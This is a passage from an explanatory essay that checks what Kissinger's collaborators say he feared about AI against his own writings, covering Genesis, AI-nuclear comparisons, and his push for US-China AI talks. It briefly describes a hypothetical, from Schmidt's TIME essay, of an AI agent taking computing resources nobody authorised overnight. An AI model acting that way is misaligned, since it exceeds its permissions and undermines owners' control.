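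Other reviewers inferred who contributed what from the authors' careers. Kirkus thought the long treatment of AI in government was "perhaps in a nod to Kissinger", and Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, credited the book with combining the rigour of a diplomat with the skills of an entrepreneur and an innovation strategist. These guesses are reasonable, but they don't establish who wrote which parts. Mundie's own plan for controlling AI covered law and diplomacy, so a chapter on politics need not be Kissinger's.

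The most specific observation about which parts are Kissinger's comes from a 2024 review by the blogger Bayesian Investor, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer thought the passages on current AI were the weakest in the book because they repeated claims that had been discredited several years earlier. He thought Kissinger had probably written them long before publication. For example, *Genesis* suggests that machine intelligence may at some stage seem eerily like that of animals, which the reviewer thought was plausible only of the best systems of 2021 or 2022. It also says that researchers have lately been working hard on "groundedness", a reliable relationship between a machine's representations and reality, which he considered accurate for 2022 but out of date by 2024. He also found the prose "peculiarly alien" and wondered whether Kissinger's German intellectual heritage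 had something to do with it.

This explanation doesn't work very well. The two surviving authors were technologists and had months to correct anything outdated. It is hard to see why they would have kept an outdated account of machine learning, even if they left Kissinger's words alone elsewhere out of respect. The dates don't fit either. Schmidt says *Genesis* began as an update after ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, so a description that was already out of date by early 2023 was old when somebody put it in. It may have come from notes for the earlier book, or one of the authors may have been behind on the research.

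The reviewer was also rather harsh about the passage on groundedness, since chatbots still made up facts in 2024 and researchers were still trying to stop them. If some of the technical passages were obsolete, Kissinger is the least likely of the three to have drafted them, because he relied on others to explain the technology.

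## What his collaborators say worried him most, checked against his own words

Nobody can say for certain who wrote which sentences of *Genesis*, so the book is not conclusive evidence of what Kissinger feared. A better test is to check each worry his collaborators have attributed to him since his death against what he said or signed while he was alive.

### As serious as nuclear weapons, and less predictable

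In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a TIME essay for the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, Schmidt (2025) quoted him as saying that AI's rapid progress might matter as much as "the advent of nuclear weapons" and be "even less predictable". A few days later, at Harvard, Allison said Kissinger saw AI as "another generation of a somewhat analogous problem", according to Alma Mater.

Schmidt gave no source for the quotation, and none has been found. It is not in *The Metamorphosis* or *The Path to AI Arms Control*, two articles in which Kissinger and his co-authors compared AI with nuclear weapons at some length. Schmidt writes only that Kissinger expressed the thought in his final years, so Schmidt may have been remembering a conversation. He has quoted Kissinger accurately on nuclear war. At Harvard he gave Kissinger's guiding principle as "no higher duty than to prevent the catastrophe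 of nuclear war", and Kissinger and Allison quote the same words from Kissinger's account of the position Nixon inherited in 1969.

Whatever its origin, the TIME quotation fits what Kissinger said elsewhere. He told CBS that an AI arms race was "a totally new problem intellectually". Three months earlier, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had written that the future now held "an entirely novel element of mystery, risk and surprise", as Bove reported. He had given one reason for the unpredictability in 2019, when, according to Gizmodo, he said that a state cannot openly threaten others with AI as it can with other weapons, and that the victim of an attack might not know for a while where it came from.

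Kissinger and Allison called AI "in some ways even more terrifying" than nuclear weapons, but thought the differences mattered at least as much as the similarities. Governments built the bomb, whereas competing companies are building AI, and the two men expected those companies to give national interests too little weight. Inspectors also can't count ideas the way they count warheads. Arms control took decades, but they thought AI needed limits before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years.

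So the quotation is a fair summary of his view. Anyone who uses it should still cite it as Schmidt's recollection.

### People giving up on their own reason

Schmidt's remark about Kissinger and the nature of reality comes from a February 2025 interview with NPR, the American public radio network. In its article, which Michigan Public carried, NPR reported that Kissinger spent some of his last years exploring how technology might warp people's understanding of reality. NPR described the chapter of *Genesis* that opens with the Aztecs as being about whether AI might conquer humanity. It also reported that the co-authors were particularly concerned about people worshipping AI or fighting it, the two responses in Kissinger's question to Schmidt.

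Kissinger's own statements during his lifetime support this worry better than any other. It is the subject of his first essay on AI and of the "deepest concern" he described at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021. In their 2019 article for The Atlantic, he and his co-authors explained the problem through Kant, who held that the structure of the human mind shapes what people take to be true. An AI system revises its version of the truth as it gathers data, and often cannot explain it. Kissinger and his co-authors compared such a system to the oracle at Delphi, which left people to interpret its cryptic messages. They had discussed building digital assistants that would decline to answer philosophical questions, especially about what is real. That idea sounds more like Kissinger than like Schmidt, a former head of Google, though they did not say whose it was.

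Schmidt's emphasis is different. He told NPR that AI systems could become "the great persuaders", letting a politician promise every voter something different. That politician would intend to deceive, just as the conquistadors intended to conquer. In Kissinger's version, the machine gives correct answers and people gradually stop asking how it reached them, so nobody has to deceive anybody. The 2019 article mentions AI manipulation of democracies only in passing and describes AI itself as "neither malicious nor kind".

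Schmidt and Kissinger also seem to have expected different public reactions to government by AI. Schmidt described a thought experiment in which an AI system governs according to a constitution, and predicted that people would revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do. Kissinger was more worried that they would go along with it.

### A power that people cannot understand

Shortly before *Genesis* came out, Axios reported on a video promoting it and quoted Kissinger as warning that humanity is "trying to wield a power it cannot possibly understand". But according to Futurism's *Are we doomed?*, the voice in the video is an AI-generated clone. The article quotes the line in slightly different words, as part of a question about the myth of King Midas. Losey says that Schmidt created the video and that the artificial voice speaks Kissinger's own words, but does not give their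 source.

Kissinger could have written or approved a script before he died, but none of the three says he did. Some of what the cloned voice says sounds like publicity copy. It explains why "Eric, Craig, and I" wrote the book, and recommends that ethics and technology "progress in tandem". On its own, the video is very weak evidence of what Kissinger thought.

The underlying worry was Kissinger's, though. Midas gets exactly what he asked for and loses his daughter, which resembles Kissinger's 2018 fear that a machine would follow an instruction without understanding its context. He also told CBS that wartime leaders would not be able to double-check a machine's advice. But "cannot possibly understand" goes further than he did. He and his 2019 co-authors wrote that people did not yet know what they were starting, "but we need to find out". He and Allison wrote that leaders understood enough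 to begin making hard choices. He also kept asking for commissions to study the subject, which suggests he thought people could come to understand it.

The 2019 article also listed "inauthentic news and videos" as something that could reduce people's trust. Five years later, Schmidt used a synthetic version of Kissinger, his co-author on the article, to promote a book.

### The arms race, and Kissinger's attempt to start talks

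Ferguson writes in the foreword to *Genesis* that Kissinger's last project was to start AI arms limitation talks between the United States and China, and that he put his remaining energy into it shortly before his hundredth birthday. The Nixon Foundation's summary of Schmidt's talk says that Kissinger was making diplomatic efforts to begin such talks at the age of 100, though it does not present this as a direct quotation from Schmidt. Both accounts could be right, since he turned 100 in late May 2023 and could have worked on this before and after. Neither account names a meeting, a date or anyone he spoke to.

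Kissinger had wanted Biden to raise AI with Xi since at least November 2022. In the spring of 2023, he told The Economist that the United States and China had "convinced themselves that the other represents a strategic danger", as Fortune reported.

That July he flew to Beijing, though he held no public office. He met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, on 18 July and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, the next day. A month earlier China had refused to let Li meet the American defence secretary, according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties*. Kissinger therefore had access his own government lacked. Caixin Global (2023), a Chinese news outlet, listed AI with Taiwan and Ukraine among the subjects he and Wang discussed, and the state-run Global Times also said they discussed AI.

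Xi received Kissinger on 20 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023) reports that Xi praised the "strategic vision" with which Kissinger, Nixon and the Chinese leaders had chosen cooperation 52 years earlier. So the visit confirms that Kissinger discussed AI at a high level in Beijing, but it doesn't show that he proposed talks there or what the Chinese answered.

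Schmidt told SCSP that his last trip with Kissinger was to China, without giving a date. He recalled that China had been two years behind, and said it was crucial for America to win the race. Two or three weeks before speaking to SCSP, at Harvard with Allison, he had stressed cooperation modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements, according to Russia Matters (2024). These positions are compatible, since a country can try to win a race and still negotiate its rules, but Schmidt's emphasis seems to depend on his audience.

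The best evidence for the effort is the article that Kissinger and Allison published on 13 October 2023, less than seven weeks before Kissinger died. They argued that only the United States and China could then train the most advanced AI models, so the two countries had a short time to agree on guidelines. They took as their example Washington and Moscow, which had discovered that even enemies shared some interests. For instance, each side would suffer if terrorists inside the other's borders got a nuclear bomb, so they told each other how they guarded their weapons.

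Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately around a Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he personally assessed the risks, how his country was preventing catastrophic uses, and how it was keeping its companies from exporting dangers. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would come later, followed eventually by an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kissinger and Allison expected the discussions to be productive because of "our discussions with key scientists in both governments". That phrase comes closest to confirming first-hand the private diplomacy that Ferguson and Schmidt describe.

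The phrase "arms limitation talks" makes the first step sound bigger than it was. It recalls SALT, in which negotiators agreed on numbers of missile launchers, whereas Kissinger and Allison asked two leaders to talk. A proposal this modest partly answers the objection in the 2019 article that governments would have to reveal secret capabilities, because a leader can describe his safety rules without revealing his best weapon. But this works only for the dangers both sides want to avoid, and does little about an AI weapon that one side thinks will win a war.

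Mitchell Reiss, who did not work on *Genesis*, offers a partial outside check on what Ferguson and Schmidt say. He worked at the College of William and Mary while Kissinger was its chancellor, from 2000 to 2005, and the two were often in contact, according to Lake Placid News' *The promise and the peril*. He was also the chief American negotiator on North Korea's nuclear programme, so he knows how such negotiations work. In *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, his review of *Genesis*, Reiss (2025) says that Kissinger devoted his final years to bringing China and America together on AI. This supports Ferguson and Schmidt, but Reiss does not say how he knows, and he could have taken it from Ferguson's foreword. "Final years" also seems too long, since the public record of the effort covers about twelve months.

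Reiss says the book proposes, among other ideas, a supranational body that could license AI production facilities and regulate their operation. In the last article Kissinger published under his name, he and Allison had dismissed a similar demand from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wanted a global governmental body to control AI. They saw it as a repeat of failed nuclear plans, such as the American one that the Soviet Union rejected after the Second World War. The book and the article may be compatible, because an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would need less power than a licensing body. Still, the licensing idea fits badly with the article.

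Others besides Kissinger were thinking about AI arms control. According to AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*, Schmidt had called for a "deterrence treaty" and complained that neither superpower had anyone to call. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) had examined what makes military AI hard to control and what governments could do early on to make later agreements more likely.

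The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* makes the most pointed objection to the Kissinger–Allison plan. It asks how Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while aiming export controls at China. Kissinger and Allison note that China lags in advanced chips but don't discuss the controls, which is a serious gap because China would presumably have raised them at the first meeting.

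### What the governments did next

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks before Kissinger died, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Reiss calls the 2024 meetings "all unproductive". In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says even this took more than a year to negotiate, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. The negotiation must therefore have begun at about the time Kissinger and Allison published their article, or earlier, so the article probably did not start it.

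Before President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, urged both governments to begin again and thought the timing was much better than in 2024. After the summit, the two governments' statements about it often did not match, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement and argued for a new détente based on one.

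The outlook was slightly better by July. The two countries appeared to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from malign actors, according to the NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. R. David Edelman, whom Brookings interviewed in 2026, had by then spent seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security. So a group much like the one Kissinger and Allison recommended in 2023 had been meeting since about 2019.

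### Schmidt's essay in TIME

*Why Kissinger Worried About AI* promises an explanation of Kissinger's views but is mostly about later events. Schmidt describes three developments that he thinks are dangerous in combination:

- Models that reason step by step, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.
- Agents that act on a computer without constant supervision, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.
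- Open-weight models, especially R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

The earliest of these came out more than nine months after Kissinger's death. Schmidt, who discloses an investment in Anthropic, also cites a cyberattack that the company had reported that same month. Kissinger cannot have worried about any of these in particular.

Apart from the untraced quotation, Schmidt reports very little about Kissinger. He says that Kissinger was his friend and mentor, had tried to prevent nuclear catastrophe, and understood that powerful inventions need vigilant stewardship. He includes no anecdotes or remembered arguments like those he tells on stage. He also writes that "we felt fundamentally optimistic" while working on *Genesis*, although he had said a year earlier that the three authors disagreed about whether humanity would survive.

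Some of Schmidt's inferences are reasonable. He imagines a business owner who leaves an AI agent to improve a supply chain overnight and finds in the morning that it has taken computing resources nobody authorised. Kissinger had worried about machines misreading instructions since 2018, and his 2019 article proposed that people should be able to disconnect an AI system from its network. Schmidt also worries about small groups making biological weapons. Kissinger and Allison had raised a similar concern when they asked whether AI might let individuals produce viruses that kill on a vast scale, though the emphasis on open weights is Schmidt's own.

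The essay's omissions are a bigger problem. Schmidt doesn't mention people losing the habit of reasoning, which Kissinger had called his deepest concern, or the attempt to start talks with China. He regrets that AI has no equivalent of the nuclear export agreements, but doesn't say that Kissinger spent part of his last year working towards one kind of AI agreement. The essay is a good guide to what worried Schmidt in late 2025, but a less reliable one to what worried Kissinger.

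### Whether Kissinger was first

Schmidt's claim at the Nixon Library that "none of us were talking about" AI's wider effects before Kissinger is wrong about the field as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, four years before Kissinger's first essay. He asked how people could keep control of machines smarter than themselves, and what would happen if one project got too far ahead for anyone to check it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he had been trying for 20 years to get the industry to take the danger seriously. AI researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

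The question of identity is older still. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain judgments to computers, however capable the machines became. His argument is probably the closest precedent for what Kissinger cared about most.

If Schmidt meant only himself and the people around him, the 2019 article gives the claim some support. It suggested "establishing a new field, an 'AI ethics'", although Bostrom and Yudkowsky had published a chapter called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* five years before. After three years of meetings, the three men apparently either didn't know the field existed or didn't think much of it.

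Even this reading is too generous to Schmidt's circle, because people who worked for him were discussing AI's effects on people and society, whether or not he was. In September 2016, when Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Google, Microsoft and several other companies founded the Partnership on AI to study those effects. He can still fairly say that Kissinger made him think about AI as a problem of history and diplomacy, and took that problem to presidents and foreign ministers.

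In their article, Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that "many have been looking to history for instruction" about AI, and then named Yudkowsky among the people they disagreed with.
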